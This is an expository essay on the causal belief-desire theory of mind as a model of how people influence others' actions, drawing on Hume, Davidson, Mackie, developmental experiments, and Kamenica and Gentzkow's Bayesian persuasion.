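# Changing what people do by changing what they believe or want: the causal theory of mind as an account of influence

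## Beliefs, desires and the idea of intervening on them

People usually explain what someone does by citing what that person wants and believes. Anne walks to the post office because she wants to send a parcel and believes the office is open. A desire is a state that moves a person towards an outcome, and a belief is a state that represents how things are, including what an action would lead to. Theory of mind is psychologists' name for the everyday ability to explain, predict and influence people by attributing such states to them. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there.

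According to the causal theory of mind, people can influence what others do because they have a model in which beliefs and desires jointly cause actions. If that is right, changing either a person's beliefs or their desires can change what they do. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) gives the example of Anne, who plans to go to the office to post a parcel. Someone who wants to keep her at home can change her belief by telling her the office is closed, or remove her desire to go by posting the parcel for her. Getting her to go when she had no such plan looks harder, since she would need both an errand and the belief that the office is open.

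### Where the account comes from

The idea that desire motivates action and belief directs it goes back at least to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People discover what causes what by reasoning, but these discoveries don't move them unless they already care about one of the things involved. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market.

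Hume also noticed that changing a belief can change a desire, so the two routes are not entirely separate. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him he is mistaken. Anne's wish to go to the post office also depends on a belief. It is an instrumental desire, because she wants to go only as a way to get the parcel sent. An intrinsic desire, by contrast, is a desire for something for its own sake. If Anne stops believing that going will get the parcel sent, she may no longer want to go.

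Philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century disputed whether reasons of this kind are causes. Many held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite a cause, according to the history in *Reasons, actions, and the will*, and Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" did most to overturn that consensus. His argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents it, starts from the fact that people often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one. Suppose Anne wants to send her parcel and also enjoys talking to the clerk. Either reason would make sense of her walk. If she went because of the parcel, something must distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had, and Davidson's answer was that the first one caused the walk. The difference matters in practice,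 because if Anne goes out to talk to the clerk, posting her parcel for her will not keep her at home.

Davidson denied that there are strict laws for predicting mental events, so even if the causal theory is true, a well-informed persuader could often be wrong about Anne.

Psychologists took up the idea as the "theory theory", which holds that children come to understand minds much as scientists come to understand nature, by forming theories about hidden causes and revising them on evidence. Gopnik and Wellman, in *Reconstructing constructivism*, restated this view in terms of probabilistic causal models. Simulation theorists, by contrast, deny that a theory is at the core of how people understand each other, and Daniel Dennett treated talk of beliefs and desires as a useful tool for rough prediction, without assuming that matching items exist inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of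 Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025) also reports Peter Carruthers's objection that the belief-desire model deals badly with habits, fast skilled performance and many emotional reactions. This bears directly on influence, because if Anne goes to the post office every Friday out of habit, reminding her that she has nothing to send may not stop her.

### Observing and intervening

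A neighbour who sees Anne put on her coat at ten can predict fairly well that she is going to the post office. If the neighbour puts the coat on her instead, the prediction fails. Anne normally puts on her coat because she has decided to go, so putting it on her doesn't affect that decision. The neighbour is observing in the first case and intervening in the second, where an intervention is a change made to one variable from outside in order to change what depends on it.

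According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosophers James Woodward and Clark Glymour and the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a formal account of causal knowledge around 2000. In Pearl's notation, P(A | B) is the probability of A given that one observes B, and P(A | do(B)) is the probability of A given that someone sets B. The two can differ greatly. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of an alarm clock that predicts the arrival of the newspaper. P(newspaper | alarm) is high because both happen in the early morning, but setting off the alarm at midnight doesn't bring the newspaper, so P(newspaper | do(alarm)) is no higher than it would be without the alarm. Smoke predicts fire because fire causes it, but making smoke doesn't start a fire.

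Small children can predict an event yet fail to intervene to bring it about. In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010) showed toddlers of about two and preschoolers of about four a block that slid across a stage, apparently by itself, and touched a base. A toy aeroplane wired to the base then lit up and spun. After a few rounds, the block touched the base and nothing happened. Sixteen of the 18 children in each group still looked towards the plane, so both groups had learned what to expect. An experimenter then handed over the block and asked the child to make the toy go. None of the toddlers moved the block to the base unprompted. Fourteen did so after a prompt, but none of them looked up to see whether the plane would start. Of the 16 preschoolers, 14 looked up.

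The result seems to depend on the kind of effect the children are waiting for. Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012), in *Giving the Giggles*, ran a similar procedure with toddlers but compared the aeroplane with a puppet that laughed. Of the toddlers who had learned the sequence and moved the block, all 15 looked up at the puppet, compared with 5 of 15 for the plane. When the puppet was blindfolded behind a wall, and so could not have seen the block, only 5 of 15 looked up. Toddlers apparently expect that they can cause reactions in others, and that those reactions depend on what the other can perceive. But a giggle at a moving block is much simpler than an action that a belief and a desire produce together, and neither experiment tested whether toddlers think they can cause such an action.

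### The false-belief task

Most research on theory of mind has tested prediction. In the false-belief task, which dates from the early 1980s, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it to a box while she is not watching. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Younger children tend to name the box, where the marble is. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the evidence, children begin to answer correctly between the ages of four and five. Researchers usually interpret this as a sign that they understand that Sally acts on what she believes.

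Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child could reach the same answer with a simpler rule, "people look for things where they last saw them". Without referring to Sally's beliefs, the rule predicts that she will look in the basket because she last saw the marble there.

If someone told Sally that the marble had been moved to the box, a child with a causal model could work out that the news would change her belief and that she would go to the box. A child who had only the rule that people look where they last saw an object would still predict the basket. That child would need another rule for people who are told about the move, and another for people who find a note about it.

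*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) makes a related point with an analogy. Sinéad doesn't know what a toxin is, but she avoids food that smells foul. Within limits, her behaviour tracks toxicity, though she represents only odour. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief has something like an odour, and describe a "minimal" theory of mind that would let someone pass many false-belief tasks by representing simpler, belief-like states. They claim only that such a theory could produce correct answers, and they accept that ordinary adults can represent beliefs as such. A correct answer about Sally could therefore come from a full causal model, a minimal one or, in the simplest versions of the task, a rule of thumb.

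### Planning to change a mind

Ho and colleagues think the emphasis on prediction leaves out half of what theory of mind is for. They compare treating it as a tool for predicting behaviour to saying that a theory of cooking is mainly useful for guessing what will come out of the kitchen.

Their main example is an office version of the Sally story. Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it this morning in the north lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go to the north lot by using the rule that when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck.

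Suppose Grace wants Harold to get his lunch. Good predictors of where he will go can mislead her about what to do. If Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, his using that door is an excellent sign that he will end up there. But if Grace urges him to take the south door today, he will step outside and turn north, because he still believes the truck is in the north lot. Using the south door is correlated with believing the truck is in the south lot, but doesn't cause that belief. With a causal model, Grace can look for something that does cause it, and tell Harold to look out of the south window, from which he can see the truck. Seeing it corrects his belief, which together with his existing desire for lunch leads him to go south.

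Conversely, an event that predicts almost nothing can be the right move. For example, Grace might want Harold to find the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke. She announces that there are free t-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a t-shirt, so only he goes to the lot, where he finds the truck. Grace could not have found this approach by looking at records of past lunches.

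Habit is another way of influencing people. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes his smile, she may come to use the phrase more often without any thought about his mind. A habit, in this sense, stores which action has been rewarded before and contains no forecast of what will follow, which is why people carry on with habits after they have stopped wanting the result. Ho and colleagues contrast habits with two kinds of model. A purely predictive model can be used to forecast behaviour but not to choose an action, while a causal model can be used for both, though this takes mental effort. To predict what Harold will do, Grace runs the model forward from the present. To change what he does, she has to search a huge number of possible remarks and deeds for one that would lead him to act differently.

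Ho and colleagues argue that it helps for the model to be abstract. "Harold wants Lebanese" doesn't specify whether he craves it or merely prefers it to pizza, and anything that ends the want counts as the same kind of intervention. Their examples are feeding him pizza until he is full and telling him that the truck has been poisoned. The second works by giving him a belief, as in Hume's example of the fruit. Even with an abstract model, the search can grow too large to finish. Ho and colleagues propose that people start with the options that come to mind most readily and then drop those that the situation rules out. For example, Grace has to drop the option of telling Harold the truth when Luke must not find out.

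This argument is about what planning requires, and it leaves open how often people plan. Ho and colleagues grant that habits plausibly account for a large share of everyday influence, and they list how to tell whether a successful influencer used theory of mind or habit as an unsolved problem. The south door example also makes the line between predictive and causal models look sharper than it is. Suppose Grace had tried hundreds of remarks on Harold, without choosing them to suit his mood, and had noted what he did after each. Her notes would be a decent guide to what to say next, even though they included nothing about beliefs or desires. But she could not get the t-shirt lie from them the first time she needed it. The case for a causal model therefore rests on new situations, and an experiment that tests for one has to put people in them. Moore and colleagues, following Ho and colleagues,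 use the term "planning theory of mind" for the ability to use a causal model of another's mind to choose what to say or do in order to change that mind.

### Persuasion and other kinds of influence

Some ways of getting Anne to the post office, or keeping her away from it, bypass her mind. A locked front door keeps her at home but leaves her belief and desire unchanged. Two people can carry her to the counter, but then her arrival is hardly something she did.

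Threats and rewards influence action through beliefs and desires. If someone offers Anne ten pounds to go, she comes to believe that going will earn her ten pounds, and her existing desire for money motivates her to go. A threat works in the same way through fear; Hume observed that the immediate threat of some grievous ill makes aversion "rise to a great height". Ho and colleagues list paying Harold, and making the north lot dangerous, among the ways to change where he wants to go. That seems fair as long as it is clear which desire has changed. Harold likes Lebanese food as much as before, and only his instrumental desire to walk to a particular lot is different. Someone who pays or threatens changes the consequences of an action, whereas a persuader tries to change only how the target sees or values those consequences, honestly or otherwise.

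A plain request changes less than any of these. "Could you drop this at the post office?" gives Anne one new belief, that the speaker would like it done, and relies on her existing willingness to help. Unlike a request, persuasion involves making a case for the action, and a good case depends on the person being persuaded. In an example from Moore and colleagues, someone trying to talk a friend into a vegan diet would do well to find out whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking.

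Some ways of influencing people are hard to classify. Posting Anne's parcel for her removes her reason to go without an argument, a threat or a locked door. Pointing Harold to the window is partly talk and partly letting him see for himself. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) extends the word "persuasion" to cover beliefs that a persuader induces by planned action. It is safer to use "intervention" for anything that changes a belief or a desire from outside, and to treat persuasion as one kind of intervention, because in some of the experiments on how people choose interventions, the participants decide where to put snacks rather than argue with anyone.

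## Why starting an action takes two changes and stopping it takes one

On the simplest version of the causal theory of mind, Anne goes to the post office if she believes it is open and wants to send something. Otherwise, she stays at home.

The number of changes it takes to start or stop her depends on what she believes and wants to begin with:

| Anne's starting state | What she does | Changes needed to make her go | Changes needed to keep her at home |
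|---|---|---|---|
| Neither B nor D | Stays | Two: add B and D | None |
| B only | Stays | One: add D | None |
| D only | Stays | One: add B | None |
| Both B and D | Goes | None | One: remove B or D |

"Two to start, one to stop" compares the top row with the bottom row. It assumes that a person who isn't going to act has neither the belief nor the desire, and that a person who is going to act has both. The second assumption is safe, because on this model nobody acts without both, but the first is often wrong. Anne may already know that the office is open but have nothing to send, in which case handing her a parcel is enough to make her go.

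Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with a light switch. Flicking it is often all anyone has to do to get light, because everything else is already in place. *The causal pie model*, which applies Rothman's approach to biology, lists five things a light at home needs: a bulb, wiring, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, there is no light. Each is therefore 100 per cent responsible for the light, which adds up to 500 per cent. By the same reasoning, it makes no sense to ask how much of Anne's walk was due to her belief and how much to her desire.

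Starting an action can take more than two changes. Anne also has to think that the office accepts parcels and that she can get there before it closes. If she lacked five of the beliefs and desires she needed, a persuader would have to supply all five, but removing any one of them would still stop her.

Stopping an action also takes less knowledge than starting one. Imagine a town where half the people believe the post office is open, half want to send something, and the belief and the desire are independent of each other. A quarter of the town goes. Of those who stay at home, a third lack both states and two thirds lack only one. If everyone believed an announcement that the office was open, only a third of the people at home would go. If everyone believed an announcement that it was closed, nobody would go. A persuader who wants someone to act has to find out what is missing or supply both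 states, but removing either state is enough to stop someone.

### Mackie's account of causes

The philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) sets out the general logic of such cases. Its main example is a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for the fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. But the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started the fire without the short-circuit.

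Mackie called a cause of this kind an "inus condition". It is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. The set is unnecessary because other sets could also produce the result. In his notation, the result occurs if and only if (AX or Y), where A is the cause, X is whatever has to accompany it, and Y covers all the other ways the result could occur. For Anne, A could be her wish to send a parcel, X her belief that the office is open, and Y any other reason to go.

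The simple model of belief and desire leaves out Y. Mackie allowed for this as a special case, in which A is necessary for the result as well as part of what is sufficient for it. He also noted that a conjunction, such as "A and X", is absent when any of its parts is, while a disjunction, such as "AX or Y", is absent only when all of its alternatives are. This is why one change is enough to stop Anne when she has a single reason to go, but may not be enough when she has several.

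Mackie's idea of a "causal field", the background that all the cases being compared share, helps with deciding where to start counting changes. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, the answer may be that he was exposed to radiation. But if we ask why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, the exposure is part of the field and can't be the answer. Likewise, anyone who says that one change is enough to get Anne out of the house is treating her belief that the office is open as part of the field. Mackie thought it generally arbitrary whether a feature counts as part of the field or as a possible cause. Persuaders have less freedom, because they can't take for granted a belief that Anne doesn't yet have.

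An event that signals another without causing it, like the alarm clock that goes off before the newspaper arrives, can also fit Mackie's formula for a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of factory hooters that sound in Manchester at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. With suitable background conditions, the hooters fit the formula for a cause of the Londoners' leaving. Mackie recognised this problem and later proposed, as a first approximation, that one event is causally prior to another if an agent could have prevented the second by preventing the first. The hooters don't meet this condition, because silencing them would not keep anyone at work in London.

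### When attempts can fail

Attempts to change someone's mind often fail. Suppose each attempt works with probability 0.7, independently of any other. If Anne starts with neither the belief nor the desire, she will go only if two attempts both work, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If she starts with both, a single attempt to remove one of them keeps her at home with probability 0.7. Trying to remove both fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance of keeping her at home rises to 0.91.

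When an attempt to change a belief or a desire takes little effort but may fail, it can make sense to try changing both, even where changing one would be enough. Wu and colleagues offer this as a reason why people in their experiments often chose to change both even when the aim was to prevent an action. Under those conditions, the choice doesn't show that a person has misunderstood how beliefs and desires combine.

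Whether a persuader would use two attempts to start an action but only one to stop it also depends on what each attempt costs. Suppose success is worth 100 to the persuader, who has to decide on all the attempts in advance. When the aim is to stop Anne, a second attempt adds 0.21 to the chance of success, so it is worth making if it costs less than 21. When the aim is to start her, the two attempts together are worth 49, so they are worth making if each costs less than 24.5. The persuader would therefore use two attempts to start her and one to stop her only if an attempt cost between 21 and 24.5. If an attempt cost less than 21, two would be worth making in either case, and if it cost more than 24.5, trying to start her would not be worthwhile. If each attempt had a 95 per cent chance of working, the range would widen to about 5 to 45.

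The pattern can reverse when attempts are very unreliable. If each attempt works with probability 0.3 and costs 10, the best plan is to make two attempts to stop Anne and none to start her. So the number of attempts a person chooses is only indirect evidence of whether they have the causal model in mind.

The ratio returns to the original two to one if the persuader can see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. If each attempt has a 0.7 chance of success, changing one state takes about 1.4 attempts on average and changing two takes about 2.9.

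This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when the same person makes both. Anne may believe whatever a trusted neighbour tells her and nothing a stranger tells her. If there is a 0.7 chance that she trusts the speaker, and her trust alone decides whether each attempt works, then both work or neither does. The asymmetry then disappears, because the chance of success is 0.7 both for starting her and for stopping her.

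The asymmetry can also disappear when a single remark changes both the belief and the desire. In an example from Wu and colleagues, telling someone that there is an ice cream truck at the park may make them want ice cream and also let them know where to get it. The number of states that have to change in the simple model can therefore differ from the number of things a persuader has to say.

### Beliefs and desires that come in degrees

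The table shows beliefs and desires as either present or absent, but both come in degrees. A common way to represent this is that a person acts when p × v exceeds c, where p is how likely they think the action is to bring about the outcome, v is how much the outcome is worth to them, and c is the effort, time or money the action requires of them.

Suppose Anne thinks there is an even chance that the office is open, so p = 0.5. Sending the parcel has a value to her of v = 10, and the effort of walking there has a disvalue of 6. She stays at home because p × v is only 5. If a neighbour's assurance raises p to 0.7, the product becomes 7 and she goes. She would also go if p stayed at 0.5 and v rose to 14, which again gives 7. Either change alone is enough to start her. Two smaller changes would also work, since p = 0.55 and v = 11 give 6.05.

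It is easy to get Anne to go because she already has some of both the belief and the desire. She still needs both, since p times v is 0 if either one is 0. If she is certain that the office is closed, p is 0 and she won't go, however important the parcel is. If she has no interest in sending anything, v is 0 and being sure that the office is open makes no difference. Strengthening her belief also has a limited effect, because p can't go above 1. If sending the parcel is worth only 5 to her and the effort of the walk counts for 6, she won't go even if she is certain that the office is open.

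The asymmetry can also reverse. Suppose Anne is nearly sure that the office is open (p = 0.9) and very keen to send the parcel (v = 20). The product is 18, three times the cost of the walk. Suppose also that a persuader can at most halve each of p and v. Halving one lowers the product to 9, which is still more than the cost, so she goes. Halving both lowers it to 4.5, so she stays. Stopping her therefore takes two changes, whereas starting her took only one when she was undecided.

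There may be no sharp threshold. In *Causal language about social interactions*, Teo, Bergey and Gerstenberg model a farmer who chooses between two options by weighing the expected reward of each against the number of steps it takes to reach it. The farmer usually picks the better option, and does so more reliably as the difference between the options grows. If Anne chooses between going and staying in the same way, with a moderate amount of randomness, she goes about 27 per cent of the time when p is 0.5 and the effort of the walk outweighs its value to her by 1. She goes about 73 per cent of the time when p is 0.7 and the value outweighs the effort by 1. Lowering p to 0.5 again brings her back to 27 per cent, so starting and stopping are equally hard in this range.

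Mackie noted that some causal statements describe how the size of an effect depends on the sizes of several factors, and that presence and absence can be treated as a limiting case of this relation. The rule that starting an action takes two changes and stopping it takes one holds exactly in that limiting case. When beliefs and desires vary in strength, how far the person is from the point at which they would act matters more than the number of changes.

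### Several reasons for the same action

Anne may have more than one reason to go. She might want to send a parcel and believe that the counter takes parcels, want to talk to the clerk and believe that he is working today, and want some stamps and believe that the office has them. If each pair of belief and desire is enough to make her go, someone who wants to stop her has to change at least one belief or desire in each pair. Stopping an action that has n separate reasons therefore takes n changes. Starting it takes at most two, because one complete pair is enough. With two reasons, starting and stopping are equally demanding, and with three or more, stopping is harder.

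If Anne has three reasons to go and each attempt to change a belief or desire has a 0.7 chance of success, one attempt at each reason has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, chance of keeping her at home. Giving her a single reason to go when she has none takes two changes, so the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

This changes if the reasons have something in common. All three of Anne's depend on the office being open, so convincing her that it is closed removes them together. In a similar example from Mackie, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured. He can't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either of these would have been enough to lose the match, and the injury led to both. A factor that belongs to every sufficient set is a necessary condition. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. Nobody gets yellow fever without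 it, though it doesn't make everyone ill, because some people are immune.

The shared element can also be a desire. Suppose Anne's only aim is to send her parcel, and she believes both that the counter is open and that there is a parcel box outside. Either belief gives her a reason to go. Telling her that the counter has closed won't stop her, but posting the parcel for her will.

How easily someone can be stopped also depends on whether each of their reasons would be enough alone. Suppose sending the parcel is worth 4 to Anne, talking to the clerk is worth 3, and the effort of the walk counts 6 against going. Neither reason alone outweighs the walk, but together they are worth 7, so she goes. Removing either one stops her. In Mackie's terms, the two reasons are parts of one sufficient set. Someone who hears Anne give two reasons for going doesn't know whether she would be harder to stop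 than a person with one.

Some reasons influence what a person does only after another reason disappears. Anne may be walking to the post office only to send a parcel, but if someone offers to post it for her, she may decide to go anyway to see the clerk. In a similar case that Mackie takes from the philosopher Konrad Marc-Wogau, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their organisation would have sent others to do it. Davidson asked which reason a person actually acted on, which is the right question for explaining Anne's walk. To prevent it, one also has to know which other reasons would still lead her to go.

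Two sufficient reasons can also operate at once. Mackie discusses a barn that catches fire when lightning strikes it just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw. He thought people would hesitate to call either one the cause, since the barn would have burned without it. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a clearer test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as influential in legal theory. On this test, something is a cause if some set of the existing conditions was sufficient for the result with it but not without it. The lightning and the cigarette both pass, because each completes a different set. So the parcel can have caused Anne's walk even if she would have walked without it. An experiment that removed only the parcel would find no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had never mattered.

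Removing a belief can even supply a new reason. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* has a diagram of a disease with five sufficient causes, one of which includes exposure to a certain factor and another the absence of that exposure. Removing the exposure rules out the first of these causes but may complete the second. Similarly, if a neighbour told Anne that the post office had closed because of a burst pipe, she might go to see whether the clerk was all right.

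### Stopping someone from staying

Keeping Anne from going to the post office is the same as getting her to stay away, and getting her to go is the same as stopping her from staying away. If any attempt to start something can be redescribed as an attempt to stop something else, it isn't obvious what distinguishes the attempts that take two changes from those that take one. On the standard definitions, producing an action means getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and preventing one means getting them not to do what they otherwise would. These definitions don't settle the matter, because a single change in someone's behaviour can fit both.

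The problem affects real experiments. Wu and colleagues count getting an animal off a chair as preventing an action (staying), but it could equally count as causing one (leaving). Strategists' distinction between deterring and compelling an opponent raises a similar question.

People readily describe an obstacle as the cause of whatever happens instead. Teo and colleagues showed 100 American adults animated scenes in which a farmer sets off towards an apple or a banana and a wizard may interfere. When the wizard blocked the way to the apple with a rock and the farmer took the banana, participants overwhelmingly chose to say that the wizard "caused" the farmer to get the banana. They could not say that he "prevented" the farmer from getting the apple, because all four available descriptions were about the fruit the farmer got. The result shows that people accept a description of what the wizard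 caused, but not that they prefer it to a description of what he prevented.

Anne goes only if B and D are both present, and she stays if either is absent. If she has neither, getting her to go takes two changes, even if we call it "preventing her from staying". The asymmetry is between an outcome that needs several conditions to hold and an outcome that needs only one of them to fail. "Produce" and "prevent" match this difference only if we count the outcome that needs all the conditions as the action.

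Philosophers have looked for a way to tell actions from omissions that doesn't depend on wording. In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard considers Jonathan Bennett's proposal one of the most promising. It starts from all the ways a person could have moved. In the version Sepielli sets out in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, a person does harm when few of those movements would have led to the harm, and allows harm when most of them would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard later argued that the test should be whether most of the movements would have left the relevant fact about the person's behaviour unchanged, not whether they would have led to the harm.

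This version suits Anne's case well. Few of the ways she could move this morning would take her to the post office, so going is the action and not going is the omission. The case of the animal on the chair is harder to classify, because it isn't clear how to count the animal's possible movements. It can scratch, stretch or turn round without leaving the chair, but it can also jump off in any direction.

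Bennett's test also does not refer to mental states, and an omission can depend on a belief and a desire of its own. Suppose Anne has a parcel to send and knows that the office is open, but is boycotting it because she believes it underpays the clerk and wants to support him. Her boycott, like the sprinkler in Mackie's example, has to be absent for the result to occur. Convincing her that the clerk is well paid would end the boycott, so getting her to go takes one change. Getting a customer who has never thought about the clerk's pay to join the boycott would take two, although telling that customer that the office is closed would still be enough to keep them at home.

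## How a persuader would choose which state to change

Someone who wants Anne to go to the post office has to decide whether to work on her beliefs or her desires. The better choice depends on which state is missing, how far the persuader can change each one, how much effort that would take, and how much the persuader knows about Anne.

Suppose her chance of going is b × d, where b is how strongly she believes that the office is open and d is how strongly she wants to send something, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With b = 0.9 and d = 0.2, the chance is 0.18. Removing her last doubts about the opening hours would raise b to 1, but would raise the chance only to 0.20. Raising d to 0.6 would raise the chance to 0.54. Changing the desire adds 0.36 and changing the belief adds 0.02, so changing the desire has more effect per unit of effort if it takes less than 18 times the effort of changing the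 belief.

Under this rule, a small increase in either b or d raises the chance by the size of that increase times the other number. Strengthening the weaker state therefore has more effect if both are equally easy to move, which they often aren't. If a persuader could raise d only from 0.2 to 0.22, the chance would rise to 0.198, and telling Anne the opening hours would work slightly better. Each change also increases the effect of the other. Once d is 0.6, raising b to 1 adds 0.06, three times as much as when d was 0.2.

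The product rule is a simplification that makes the chance of acting rise smoothly, whereas in the threshold model Anne either goes or stays. It can also mislead a persuader addressing a whole town. If 90 per cent of people believe the office is open and 20 per cent want to send a parcel, 18 per cent will go only if the belief and the desire are independent. If everyone with a parcel has already checked the opening hours, 20 per cent go, and announcing the hours achieves nothing. If the 10 per cent who think the office is closed all have parcels, only 10 per cent go, and the same announcement doubles the number.

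Researchers have given this choice little attention. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, observe that few people have worked out whether to target someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and Cruz and colleagues (2025) find little theoretically grounded work on which arguments to put in a message. One exception is a method for media campaigns that Hornik and Woolf proposed in 1999. *Validating the Hornik & Woolf approach to choosing media campaign themes* (2019) describes the method as measuring how closely each belief is associated with the intention to act and how many people already hold it, then combining the two into a "percentage to gain".

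For example, suppose that 18 per cent of a town intends to go to the post office. Nine in ten people believe it is open, and 20 per cent of them intend to go, while none of the others do. Convincing the remaining tenth would raise the total to 20 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Only three in ten believe that posting a parcel is cheaper than using a courier. Of these, 32 per cent intend to go, compared with 12 per cent of the rest. If everyone came to believe it and then intended to go at the same rate as those who already believe it, the total would rise to 32 per cent, a gain of 14 points.

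That last step treats a correlation as a cause. People may have looked up the price because they had already decided to send something, in which case telling others the price would do little. *Predictive Validity of an Empirical Approach for Selecting Promising Message Topics* tested the assumption in a randomised experiment, comparing messages about promising beliefs with messages about less promising ones. Contrary to expectation, all the messages strengthened people's intentions. Messages about the less promising beliefs seemed to work by changing beliefs they didn't address, so a persuader may succeed even with the wrong choice of belief.

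### The value of asking first

Suppose a persuader knows that Anne lacks either the belief or the desire, and that it is the belief with probability 0.6. The persuader has time for one message, which works with probability 0.8 if it supplies what is missing and never works otherwise. The best guess is to tell her that the office is open, which succeeds 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of the time. If the persuader first asks Anne why she isn't going, and she answers accurately, the message will always address the right state and succeed 80 per cent of the time. Matching the odds, by addressing the belief 60 per cent of the time and the desire 40 per cent, would succeed only about 42 per cent of the time.

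Asking therefore adds 32 percentage points in this case. In general, it adds 0.8 times the chance that the persuader's best guess is wrong. That comes to 40 points if the two states are equally likely to be missing, but only 8 points if the persuader is 90 per cent sure which one is missing. Asking adds nothing if the answer would not change what the persuader does. For example, a persuader who cannot give Anne an errand will talk about the opening hours whatever she says.

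Anne may not know what is holding her back, or may prefer not to say. If her answer is right 75 per cent of the time, acting on it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If her answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, the persuader might as well guess.

Asking is also less useful if there is time for a second message. A persuader who starts with the opening hours and, if that fails, offers an errand will succeed 80 per cent of the time without asking anything. This takes 1.52 messages on average, compared with one question and one message for someone who asks first. So asking first saves effort only if a question takes less than about half the effort of a message.

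The gap between 48 and 80 per cent depends on assuming that a message about the wrong state does nothing, so real differences between messages may be smaller. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports that replacing one form of a message with another tends to make a small and highly variable difference. But that finding concerns how to design a message, and telling someone the opening hours when they have nothing to send is a more basic mistake.

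### How far honest information can move a rational target

The product rule allows a persuader to set b at any level, but real targets have reasons for what they believe, and a rational one changes her mind only in response to evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a persuader can achieve with such a target. Their persuader can't pay, threaten or otherwise change what the target gets from each action, so the target's desires stay fixed and only her beliefs can change.

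Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both start out thinking it is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but has to report the full result honestly.

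If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs an investigation that settles the matter every time, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He can do better with an investigation that is deliberately imperfect. It points to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and also in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to the 30 who are guilty and to 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees this result, Bayes's rule gives her a probability of guilt of

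0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. She acquits the other 40 defendants, knowing that they are innocent. The conviction rate is therefore 60 per cent, even though the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

No investigation can get more than 60 per cent of defendants convicted. Choosing an investigation is like sorting 100 defendants' case files into piles. The judge convicts everyone in a pile if at least half of the defendants in it are guilty, and since only 30 of the 100 are guilty, those piles can contain at most 60 files in total.

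The sorting also shows why the prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief. However he arranges the files, 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty. In the best investigation, her belief is 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the other 40 per cent, which averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, her starting belief. If she expected an investigation to raise her estimate on average, she would already have reason to raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint, because for every spread of beliefs with that average, some investigation produces it.

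The prosecutor gains because the judge's action doesn't change in proportion to her belief. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt him, since she was going to acquit anyway, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 gets him a conviction. The judge gains nothing, because she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which makes her right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

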